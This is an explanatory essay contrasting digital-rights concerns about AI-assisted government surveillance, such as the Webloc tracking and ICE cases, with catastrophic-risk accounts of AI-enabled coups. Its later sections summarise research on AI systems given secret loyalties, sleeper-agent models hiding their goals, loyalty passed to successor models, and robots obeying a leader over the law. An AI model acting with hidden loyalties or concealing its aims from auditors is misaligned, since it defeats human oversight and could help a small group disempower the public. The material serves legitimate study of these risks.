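# State abuse of rights and lasting takeover by AI developers or AI systems: two accounts of how AI concentrates power

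## What are the two threat models, and who holds them?

Governments already use artificial intelligence to help decide whom to watch, stop or deport, and a handful of companies are trying to build AI systems that can do most of the work people now do. Two groups of critics worry about how this affects who holds power. Digital-rights groups, which defend privacy, free expression and due process against governments and companies, fear that officials will use AI to watch, sort and punish people. Catastrophic-risk thinkers give priority to AI outcomes that are very large or irreversible, and they fear that a few leaders, a company or AI systems themselves will gain permanent control.

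Each of these fears is a threat model, meaning a stated account of who could cause harm, by what means, to whom and under what conditions. The term comes from computer security, where engineers decide which attackers a system must withstand before choosing its defences. The choice of attacker matters just as much in politics, where someone worried about a police agency will ask for warrant requirements and someone worried about a coup will ask who controls the army's software.

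### One tracking system, two readings

Both fears apply to Webloc, a location-tracking system that the American vendor Penlink sells to police forces, militaries and intelligence services. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reconstructed how it works from leaked sales documents and procurement records in *Uncovering Webloc* (2026). Apps and advertising auctions on ordinary phones produce records that contain an advertising ID (a code that marks the device), a time and a position. Webloc draws on such records from up to 500 million devices, refreshes them every four to 24 hours and offers three years of history. An analyst can draw a boundary on a map, for example around a square where a march is gathering, get a list of the phones inside it, and follow any of them. A phone's usual locations at night and during the day are probably its owner's home and workplace. A Mexican reseller told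 El Salvador's police in 2021 that finding the person behind the device was vital.

The American Civil Liberties Union explains that the anonymous-looking ID gives little protection because each person's pattern of movement between home, work and school is unique. In September 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports migrants, paid $2 million for Webloc and a sister tool, Tangles, which monitors social media and tries to match faces. ICE can query both without a warrant, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026).

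Webloc on its own is a very large database with a map. Language models can link the phones in it to people, and those people to their opinions. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by a Brennan Center author, explains that older tools joined datasets by matching a shared name or telephone number, whereas a language model can identify the writer of an anonymous text from its substance and style. An analyst can also ask for everyone with a given trait. One of the article's sample questions is who in a dataset is likely to take part in an ICE protest.

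Public evidence covers only parts of this chain. Vendor documents describe the tracking, and academic studies support the claims about inference. The known files on protesters, however, came from tools other than Webloc. In 2020, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland. Penlink also disputes part of this account. It told Citizen Lab that Webloc holds only location data, which its suppliers gather with users' consent, and that customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and traffickers. Citizen Lab could not verify that Webloc holds only location data.

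For a digital-rights lawyer, the harm is done once the state has a file on someone. Michael Khalili tracked immigration officers in Minneapolis, and in March 2026 he lost his place in Global Entry, a programme for pre-screened air travellers, a day after an exchange with ICE. USA Today's *ICE secretly tracked protesters* recounts how the newspaper sued and obtained an "Agitator Log" with 60 entries on protesters and legal observers, including descriptions of their cars and number plates. Khalili recognised his black Hyundai and the dates. The timing does not prove that he lost his travel status because of an entry in the log, and personal details are blacked out in the released copy. But DHS had denied for months that any such database existed. His lawyer argues that officers retaliated against people for speech that the First Amendment protects. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and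 Technology argue in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and its attached brief that AI makes this kind of intrusion cheap enough to apply to everyone, and that American statutes let agencies buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain.

Catastrophic-risk thinkers ask what happens when whoever controls the same equipment intends never to leave office. Opponents of a ruler have to find one another before they can remove him, and a government that can list likely protesters in advance can reach them before they organise. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar warns that surveillance, persuasion and control technologies could let small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule. On this view, Khalili's lost travel privilege is a minor injury but a useful warning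 of that larger danger.

### What "power" and "entrenchment" mean here

The two accounts differ on how much has to go wrong before alarm is justified, and the second camp's definitions make the difference exact. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power concentration is a shift of that ability into fewer hands, and it comes in degrees. Hadshar points out that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, but no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as one per cent. Entrenchment, or lock-in, is a distribution of power or a set of values so stable that those outside it can no longer change it.

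Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases that meet three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become self-reinforcing, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. ICE's purchases arguably meet the first condition, at least in a small way. They don't meet the other two, because sixty log entries are nowhere near a majority and a newspaper with a lawyer could still force the log's release.

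A government can therefore violate rights on a large scale for years without meeting the definition. During the Vietnam War, the US Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security, but voters continued to replace presidents. An actor could also meet the definition without clearly violating anyone's rights. Hadshar describes a company or country that pulls so far ahead in AI that its economy outgrows the rest of the world combined. Such an actor might decide most things that matter without keeping an unlawful file on anyone, and a lawyer would struggle to find anyone who could sue. So the rights violations that worry one camp can be an early stage of what worries the other, but they aren't always.

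### The two accounts side by side

The table shows the typical form of each account. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Redress is a legal remedy for someone who has already been harmed.

| | Digital-rights account | Catastrophic-risk account |
|---|---|---|
| Actor feared | Police, immigration and intelligence agencies, and the firms that supply them | A head of state, the leaders of a frontier developer, or AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend |
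| Victim | Identifiable people, often migrants, minorities and protesters | Almost everyone, including later generations |
| Means | Purchased data, face recognition, watchlists, profiling | Large AI workforces, military AI loyal to one person, AI systems with hidden loyalties, control of information |
| Time scale | Now | Years to decades ahead |
| Reversibility | Partial: courts can free, compensate and correct, if the victim finds out | Little or none after entrenchment |
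| Kind of evidence | Court filings, released and leaked documents, named cases | Historical comparison, trends in AI capability, scenarios, expert judgement |
| Preferred remedy | Warrants, privacy statutes, limits on particular uses, redress | Audits for hidden aims, AI trained to follow the law, wider access to strong models, whistleblower protection |

The rights groups have stronger evidence than the catastrophic-risk thinkers, though their advantage is smaller than it seems. They can cite specific, dated cases, but they see only what agencies fail to hide. Citizen Lab sent 96 freedom-of-information requests about Webloc to European and British bodies, and 39 British police forces would neither confirm nor deny that they held any relevant information. Catastrophic-risk thinkers have a harder problem because no one has yet used AI in the way they fear. Hadshar calls the economic routes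 to extreme concentration "quite speculative" and acknowledges the objection that AI may never become capable enough for her argument to hold.

That objection has little force against the digital-rights account, which applies to mediocre AI as well as brilliant AI, since software can do harm by failing. The ACLU and CDT report that American police have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after face-recognition software misidentified them. The takeover account therefore depends largely on how capable AI will become, while the digital-rights account can leave that question open. This difference also explains the remedies. A digital-rights lawyer can ask a judge for an order against an existing programme. Someone who expects that there may be no independent judge after a takeover has to act before the power exists, on weaker evidence.

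### Where each account comes from

Civil-liberties litigation shaped the first account, the digital-rights threat model. The ACLU was counsel in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, which the Supreme Court dismissed in 2013 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. It was also counsel in *ACLU v. Clapper*, in which an appeals court held in 2015 that Congress had not authorised the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A lawsuit needs an injured person, a defendant and a law that the defendant broke, and the threat model includes the same three elements.

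In Europe, the account draws more on data protection law, which requires a legal basis for handling personal data and gives people rights over what others hold about them. In its documents for Webloc, the vendor claims that the collection complies with European rules and rests on the consent of the people tracked. The main organisations that support the account include the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in the United States, and AlgorithmWatch and the EDRi network in Europe.

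The second account grew out of research on existential risk, the study of dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Much of that research draws on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, since most of the people who will ever live may not yet have been born. On this view, a permanent tyranny is far worse than one that lasts ten years because it harms every later generation. Hadshar's argument does not require accepting all of longtermism, because she also gives weight to the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong.

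The organisations concerned with takeover are fewer and newer. 80,000 Hours, which ranks the world's problems by scale, neglect and solvability, puts takeover by AI systems themselves at the top. Forethought, a research group, studies how people might use AI to seize a state. Davidson, who works there on what he calls AI-enabled human coups, came from the funder Open Philanthropy and the British government's AI Security Institute. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people who work on reducing AI-enabled power concentration, whereas the ACLU has more than 1.5 million members. As of September 2025, she knew of one public grant programme for this work, worth $4 million.

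### Neither camp fears only one kind of actor

Rights groups fear companies as well as the state, and catastrophic-risk thinkers fear states as well as companies and machines. The AI Now Institute, an American research institute that criticises the technology industry, wrote in 2023 and repeated in 2025 that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It argues that the industry measures progress largely by scale, which requires computing power, data and specialised staff, and that a few large firms already own or employ most of these. By 2025, AI Now observes, the challengers that had looked ready to upset the market either depended on the largest firms or had joined them, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. EFF wants privacy legislation that covers all corporate surveillance as well as an end to government purchases from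 data brokers, and it warns against rules that would let today's largest firms block new competitors.

Catastrophic-risk thinkers also see the state as a source of danger. Forethought names heads of state among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power, relying on AI instead of human supporters. Hadshar's account of how a military coup could happen without soldiers begins with an army whose AI systems obey a head of state or an official over the law.

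Rights groups also worry about the survival of democracy. Quintin (2026), in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, writes for EFF that aspiring autocrats use the surveillance industry to threaten democracy and that anti-democratic forces will find the industry irresistible. His colleague Matthew Guariglia argues in The New Republic's *How ICE Keeps an Eye on Protestors* that surveillance is infrastructure, which a government can use for purposes other than those it stated when buying it. That is close to the catastrophic-risk reading of Webloc.

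Members of each camp also disagree with one another. EFF recommends looking at who uses AI, which products they use and how, while AI Now regards questions about individual applications as a distraction, along with the "moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds". Some catastrophic-risk thinkers see an advantage in having a single AI developer, since it would have no rival pushing it to skimp on safety. Hadshar accepts this but thinks there are other ways to manage the risk.

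Rights groups split again when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sued the Department of War, which had moved to blacklist the company after it refused to drop contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. ACLU and CDT called the company's stance laudable. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by the libertarian Cato Institute and the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, supported Anthropic. In Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), four organisations backed neither party and objected that Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons ignored the danger that semi-autonomous AI already poses to civilians.

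Some people belong to both camps. Stead and Hobbs, who write about extreme and lasting disempowerment, start with the severe harm and death that repressive regimes already cause. The ACLU and CDT's civil-liberties brief about phone data and warrants quotes an essay on the risks of powerful AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In it, Amodei imagines a government using AI to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow".

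## How do digital-rights groups say AI helps governments harm people?

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) give the fullest version of the digital-rights account in the brief that quotes Amodei, which they filed in March 2026 in Anthropic's suit against the Department of War. They describe how an agency buys or collects records, and software then links the records to a person and infers that person's traits and associations. The agency then turns the inferences into a list or a score, and an official acts on it.

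### From a phone to a list

Much of the data used for this surveillance is for sale. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch explains how brokers get the data that feeds Webloc from apps and advertising auctions. Brokers pay app developers to include a small package of code that sends the phone's location to the broker. Brokers can also take part in the auctions, where every participant, even a losing one, can keep the data in a request for bids.

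The ACLU and CDT give the example of X-Mode, a company that collected location data through code in a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps, then sold it to American military customers. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, has acknowledged buying the locations of American phones for two and a half years, and its policy requires only internal approval to search them. The National Security Agency (NSA) and several other military bodies have bought "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

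The ACLU and CDT's main claim about AI is that it can identify the people behind thousands of these location trails and add browsing records, social media posts and anything else the agency holds. They argue that AI can process in moments datasets that would once have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months, but they cite no measurement of this.

Software can also guess what people think. The FBI, DHS and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have each bought access to a platform that maps a user's friends and followers and estimates the user's attitudes from the words in their posts. Tracking a person's location is revealing even without such software. In 2012 Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed some of the visits it exposes, including trips to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a union meeting and a mosque.

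Officials can then act on the results. CBP analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. DHS and ICE use AI to find leads for immigration enforcement and to choose people for watchlists. The State Department uses AI to search online speech for "alleged terrorist sympathies", and the news site Axios reported in March 2025 that the department would use AI to revoke the visas of foreign students who appeared "pro-Hamas".

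The ACLU and CDT support each step with documents or news reports, but the examples come from different agencies and programmes, and none follows one person from a purchased record to an arrest or deportation. The groups therefore give good evidence of what agencies can do and have bought, but much weaker evidence of how often purchased records lead to arrests or deportations.

### Why American law does not stop it

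The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant to search. In two cases from the 1970s, however, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for some records they give to a business, such as bank records and the telephone numbers they dial. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, exposed a few files about each person then, but today almost everything a phone does leaves a record with some company, and software can read all those records together.

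The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it held that police had carried out a search by obtaining a suspect's past locations from his phone companies. Agencies have read that ruling narrowly. The DIA maintains that the ruling doesn't address purchases or national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, has suggested that the seller's consent may be enough. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) reports that most government bodies that have considered the question reached a similar conclusion, although some decided that the Fourth Amendment does regulate purchases. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

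Three months after the ACLU and CDT filed their brief, the Supreme Court widened the protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. After two rounds of narrowing, Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining only a couple of hours of data did not count as a search, and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google store his location. The majority rejected both arguments.

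Neither ruling settles whether buying the same data is a search, because in both cases the police compelled a company to hand it over. Resch knows of no court that has directly decided the question. Jake Laperruque, a CDT lawyer who worked on the brief, compares buying the data to police without a warrant paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key to a tenant's home. The agencies see the data as a commercial product bought from a willing seller.

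The *Chatrie* opinion gives Laperruque's side more support than it had in March. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the Court as asking how sensitive the data are and whether the user shared them because he wanted the company to see or use them. Few people who open a weather app want a data broker to record their movements. But both questions concern what the phone's owner can expect, while the agencies' argument is about what the government did. A judge could accept everything in *Chatrie* and still hold that a purchase is not a search. Even a win for the rights groups might change little in practice, since a search only has to be "reasonable", as a commentator at Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out.

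Congress could close the gap by statute, but the main law on stored electronic records dates from 1986 and does not cover data brokers. It requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena when they demand certain records from communications and computing services. Internal rules add little protection. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a departmental function requires it, and the Pentagon counts anything on sale to the public as publicly available. The ACLU supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but Congress has not passed it.

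Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) creates another gap by letting agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They target nearly 300,000 people and organisations and collect hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans who write to the targets. Analysts can then search these communications for information about Americans, also without a warrant.

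Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court approvals let collection continue until March 2027. The House had voted 235 to 191 to renew it, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* By late November, supporters of renewal were trying to attach it to a larger bill, and reform groups feared this would prevent a separate vote on a warrant rule.

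Better rules would still depend on people finding out when the government breaks them. The ACLU and CDT describe a practice called parallel construction, in which investigators recreate the evidence trail so that a defendant never learns about the surveillance that led to him. When people sue over surveillance, the government argues, as it did in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, that they can't show anyone watched them. If they can show it, the government may claim that the case would expose state secrets.

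### Wrong results, accurate results and silence

The groups don't distinguish between three harms that need different remedies. One is error. The ACLU and CDT cite 12 known wrongful arrests that resulted from face-recognition mistakes. An error rate can't be calculated from that figure, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many mistaken arrests never became public. The Washington Post investigation behind the figure found that police ignored standards after a match, so the officers were also at fault. The ACLU and CDT add that automated watchlists and border checks could easily perpetuate racial and religious profiling, but they give no figures for this.

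Better software would reduce these errors, but it would make surveillance of dissent more effective. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports on a letter that more than two dozen groups, including the ACLU, CDT and EFF, sent to congressional leaders in November 2026. The groups wrote that officials had abused Section 702 to spy on protesters of the left and right and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although giving money to a candidate is legal. They don't attribute these searches to AI, but they expect it to lead to more of them because it makes Americans' data easier to compile and analyse.

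People may also censor themselves because they expect someone to be watching. The ACLU and CDT argue that mass surveillance makes people less willing to speak openly, join groups that the government may be investigating, or read about sensitive subjects online. This may be the most important of the three harms for a democracy, since it reaches people whom no official ever singles out, but it also has the least evidence behind it. The ACLU and CDT do not measure how much people hold back, which is hard to do because someone who decides not to post or march leaves no record of the decision. A good study would have to compare what people read, wrote or joined before and after they learned of a surveillance programme.

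Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, gives a reason to doubt that surveillance makes people censor themselves. He worked on the Guardian's reporting of the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA in 2013, and he recalls that after some initial outrage "the world largely shrugged". But public indifference is weak evidence against self-censorship, because a person can be indifferent to the news and still avoid certain searches. People may also have been indifferent because they assumed that nobody had time to look at their files. Ball notes that London is full of cameras but no one is watching what they record.

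### What the agencies answer, and what AI adds

Officials say that their programmes are lawful and that the country needs them. The Department of War says it wants AI only for lawful uses. FBI Director Kash Patel called the bureau's data purchases constitutional and said they had produced "some valuable intelligence", according to My Privacy Blog. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports a defence of Section 702 by Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. Cotton said that well over half of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing derive from Section 702, and that it has stopped terrorist attacks and shipments of deadly drugs.

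*Chatrie* shows how location data can help the police. The investigation had gone cold before Google's records pointed to Chatrie. Fritze (2026), in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, reports that searches then turned up robbery notes, nearly $100,000 in cash and a pistol. But the police had obtained a warrant, though the courts have yet to decide whether it was valid. Cotton's figure likewise concerns all of Section 702, while the reformers want a judge's approval before analysts search the data it collects for Americans. The agencies would have a better reply if they could show how often a warrant requirement would have made them lose a lead, which neither Cotton's figure nor Patel's answer does.

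The agencies also point to their own safeguards. Patel has told Congress that more than 99 per cent of the FBI's Section 702 searches comply with the rules. Critics reply in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the count may be incomplete. According to press reports, the court that oversees the programme criticised the government in an undisclosed ruling for using filter tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. Even a well-run audit of logged searches would miss these unlogged ones.

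Much of this predates modern AI. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of virtually every American phone call under a statute that covered only "relevant" records, on the theory that some of them might prove useful. Ball recalls that when Congress asked for successes, the agency could point only to one $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Mass surveillance in that period violated privacy on a vast scale, but officials had too few people to make sense of the records, which limited what they could do with them.

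The argument that AI matters is that it removes that limit. Something similar happened with geofence requests, which don't need AI. Jacobs reports in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant* that Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Jason Hong, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Jacobs that when costs fall this far, police "might be more prone to use it all the time". Language models could similarly reduce the work of reading and comparing files. The ACLU and CDT warn that they also give agencies a new reason to collect everything, since officials can claim that AI may find patterns in data that looks irrelevant today.

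Ball describes a scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI-operated accounts that join protesters' private chat groups. By the day of the march, the police have loaded the organisers' names and faces into their systems. No one has shown that a government has done this, but Ball argues that existing models could do it and that only policy and budgets now prevent it.

### What the account leaves out

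The chain ends when an official acts against somebody, who may then be able to go to court. Chatrie could challenge the search because prosecutors used the results against him. Google had first given police anonymised data on 19 users, most of whom may never have learned that they were on the list. A government could also use purchased data to learn where an opposition movement is growing, then quietly adjust its policing, its propaganda or the timing of an election. This would weaken the opposition and make the government harder to remove, but nobody would have a case to bring because the government need not arrest or deport anyone.

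The groups' remedies also depend on independent judges and on agencies that obey them. The ACLU and CDT know how far a government can go without openly defying the law. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers secretly declared a warrantless wiretapping programme lawful, and outsiders could not read their reasoning for years. The brief proposes clearer limits on what the state may do with AI, including limits that companies like Anthropic set for themselves, but it offers no plan for an executive that loses in court and ignores the ruling.

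## How could a small group use AI to take control of a state?

A president who ignores a court ruling still needs officials and soldiers who will ignore it too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought report, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI developers as possible plotters, even in established democracies. The report says a plotter would more plausibly begin by wanting only a moderate amount of power than by planning a coup, and might come to believe that a catastrophe will follow unless he takes charge.

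### The AI workforce

The argument assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuading people, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that AI in April 2025 fell far short of this, but they thought it plausible within five to ten years. They base that estimate partly on forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who have an interest in being optimistic. They also cite a 2023 survey of experts, in which the median date for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

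They also estimate how many copies of such an AI one company could run by 2030. The research group Epoch AI forecasts that the largest AI company will then have the computing power of 100 million H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. Each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the forecast assumes the company uses 40 per cent of this capacity. Multiplying these numbers gives 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³, operations a second.

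Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, 10²³ operations a second could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so one copy can work as many hours as almost five people.

| Operations a second for one brain | Copies the company could run | Equivalent in human workers |
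|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |

The estimate for the brain matters most, because its two ends differ by a factor of 10,000. If the chip forecast were double the true figure, correcting it would only halve the answer. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end of the range of answers. They think recent progress in AI makes the lower figures for the brain more plausible, and they expect AI systems that do AI research to find further efficiency gains.

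The calculation is generous, however, because it assigns all the computing power in use to the AI workforce, leaving none for training new models or serving customers. It also assumes that AI matches the brain's efficiency. If AI needed a hundred times as many operations as a brain, the company could run only 10,000 to 100 million copies.

The world has about 20 million full-time research workers. The AI workforce would be between a quarter of that size and 2,500 times that size. But a plotter may not need to outnumber the world's scientists. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Even a million expert copies working around the clock would be a far larger staff. The quality of the AI therefore matters more to the argument than the number of copies.

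### Singular loyalty

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse an order. In 1973, the top two officials in the US Justice Department resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. An AI workforce could instead have singular loyalty, meaning it would obey one leader or small group over the law.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect this to happen by default, since there would be pressure to make AI in government and the military follow the law. In one of their scenarios, it happens without anyone planning a coup. A military buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the generals want them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. The robots then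 carry out some illegal orders.

Clearer rules would solve only part of this problem. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI system may know less about the situation than a human officer and be easier to deceive. Militaries have designed their AI to follow instructions and left legal judgments to human operators. To block a coup, a robot would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insists is lawful, and generals may not trust it to make that judgment.

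### Secret loyalty

A company's chief executive has no army, but he could try to give AI systems a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve his interests. Such a system would pass its tests and behave normally until he called on it. Building one is harder than planting a backdoor, which makes a model respond abnormally to a few chosen inputs, because a secretly loyal system would have to pursue his interests in situations nobody had foreseen.

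Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But according to the report, this kind of deception was basic and easy to detect in 2025. Training it into a prominent model also took a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice.

Automated AI research would replace those colleagues with AI systems. The executive could tell these systems to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models would do the same to their successors. Eventually the company or its customers would use the models to develop military systems. Inspecting the weapons when the military buys them might be too late, because the models that designed them would already be compromised.

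Auditors' ability to catch this depends heavily on what they can see. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but an executive with much better AI than theirs might hide an objective more thoroughly.

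### Exclusive access

If everyone had equally capable AI, people could use it to stop one another from seizing power. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer people to have access to the best systems, partly because the cost of developing a leading model grows 2.5-fold each year. Governments might also merge rival projects for security reasons, and a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

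A company could also pull ahead of its rivals once AI does its research. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve as it approaches and passes human ability, estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would bring three years of progress at the recent pace in the first four months after AI research is fully automated (Filan, 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). In that case, a rival four months behind would be about as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

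Some trends work against concentration. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, so companies with less money can often match a leading model one to two years later. In Epoch AI's data on the most expensive models, all those from 2000 to 2020 came from four groups, while those after 2020 came from more than twenty. Davidson and colleagues consider these trends weaker than the pressures towards concentration, but their judgement depends largely on a rapid acceleration in AI progress that nobody had observed when they wrote.

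Access could also narrow inside a company. Employees use "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. As these models become more dangerous, a company will probably restrict them, but its chief executive could demand an exemption. Once AI replaces the human researchers, few other people would need access. Outsiders might not know how capable the models were, since in April 2025 no law required developers to disclose what their internal systems could do.

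### How the three conditions reinforce one another

The report's fictional Project Prometheus shows how one condition can lead to another. The US government merges its AI projects in 2030 and puts Dr Reeves in charge. He replaces the human researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, which leaves no one to object when he orders them to build secret loyalties into every later model. No outside body has AI good enough to find these loyalties, and the military deploys the compromised systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

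Exclusive access to a superhuman AI adviser would also help a head of state. The adviser could tell him how to persuade the military to accept AI systems loyal to him, and could work out in advance which systems would support a coup. Davidson and colleagues think militaries are unlikely to buy AI trained to take part in coups, and more likely to buy AI that no one has trained for that situation and that might simply keep following orders. A plotter would therefore gain a lot from knowing how that AI would behave.

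Secret loyalties can in turn widen the gap in access. A model could use its full capabilities only for its controller, or give the controller's opponents misleading advice.

### Turning an automated army on the state

In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Wiblin (2025) interviews Davidson about three routes to power: subverting an existing army, building a private one, and dismantling checks and balances while holding elected office.

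More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be. An army of robots loyal only to the head of state would remove that protection. Even a small robot force could be enough. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

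Such coups worked because other forces stayed out, so they are weak evidence about a country where many other units would intervene. Davidson and colleagues answer that a plotter could use his control of the command system to hold those units back even if he could not make them fight for him. Human soldiers could also be vulnerable if their officers relied on a single AI adviser, because someone who hacked it could tell every officer at once that the coup had already succeeded.

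The main obstacle to this route is procurement. A military would first have to field fully autonomous weapons in large numbers and then accept a command structure that puts one person's orders above the law. Lawyers, officers and legislators could object at both points, perhaps years before any coup. The authors fear that an arms race would override these objections, especially if AI improved weapons so quickly that any delay looked dangerous.

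### A company that hijacks or builds an army

An executive outside the chain of command could build secret loyalties into the AI that a military buys, but he would have to get them past the military's tests. That would be easiest if only his company had the expertise to run those tests.

He could also hack the weapons, but he would need to break into enough different systems at once, before anyone shut them down. If one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry and reused the same software, a few flaws might let him into the majority.

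Building an army is the most ambitious option. In another of the report's scenarios, a company automates its staff, makes years of technological progress in months and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make swarms of tiny drones that neutralise key officials.

A chief executive who secretly built a military force would have to hide it until it was ready. Today any private army requires many people, some of whom would reveal it. Automation would remove the need for those people, but factories and large deliveries of materials would still be hard to hide. Davidson and colleagues consider a secret build-up less plausible than a chief executive openly growing his company's industrial capacity and later converting it to military use. They doubt that antitrust law would stop that growth in time, because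 lawsuits take years and a monopoly is legal in the United States unless the company behaves anti-competitively.

### An elected leader who removes the checks

The third route requires no armed AI, so it depends least on future robotics. In relatively mature democracies, including Venezuela, Hungary and Poland, elected leaders have already weakened the institutions that constrain them. Political scientists call this backsliding, and in extreme cases it ends with the leader ruling alone.

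AI would help such a leader by doing work that now requires staff. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the people to enforce them. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use these powers selectively against opponents and extend the surveillance that digital-rights groups already document. He could also use AI to replace civil servants who might refuse an order or leak it, including those who run elections.

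Davidson and colleagues imagine a president who puts all advanced AI under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with precisely targeted messages, while he sues his opponents and puts the public under surveillance. He then launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and takes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone can resist.

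He has to get past courts, legislators, journalists and voters, who have time to react because the process takes years. But each step can look lawful, so opponents may struggle to agree on when to stop him. AI may also make the public less able to punish him. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens than those that depend on taxpayers, and the paper predicts a similar effect if most revenue came from AI companies.

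### Slower routes through wealth and information

In the version of her profile that 80,000 Hours published in December 2025, Hadshar notes that no single government today makes all the important decisions in the world, so a coup in one country could still fall far short of extreme power concentration. Economic growth and control over information could then complete that concentration, or bring about much of it without a coup.

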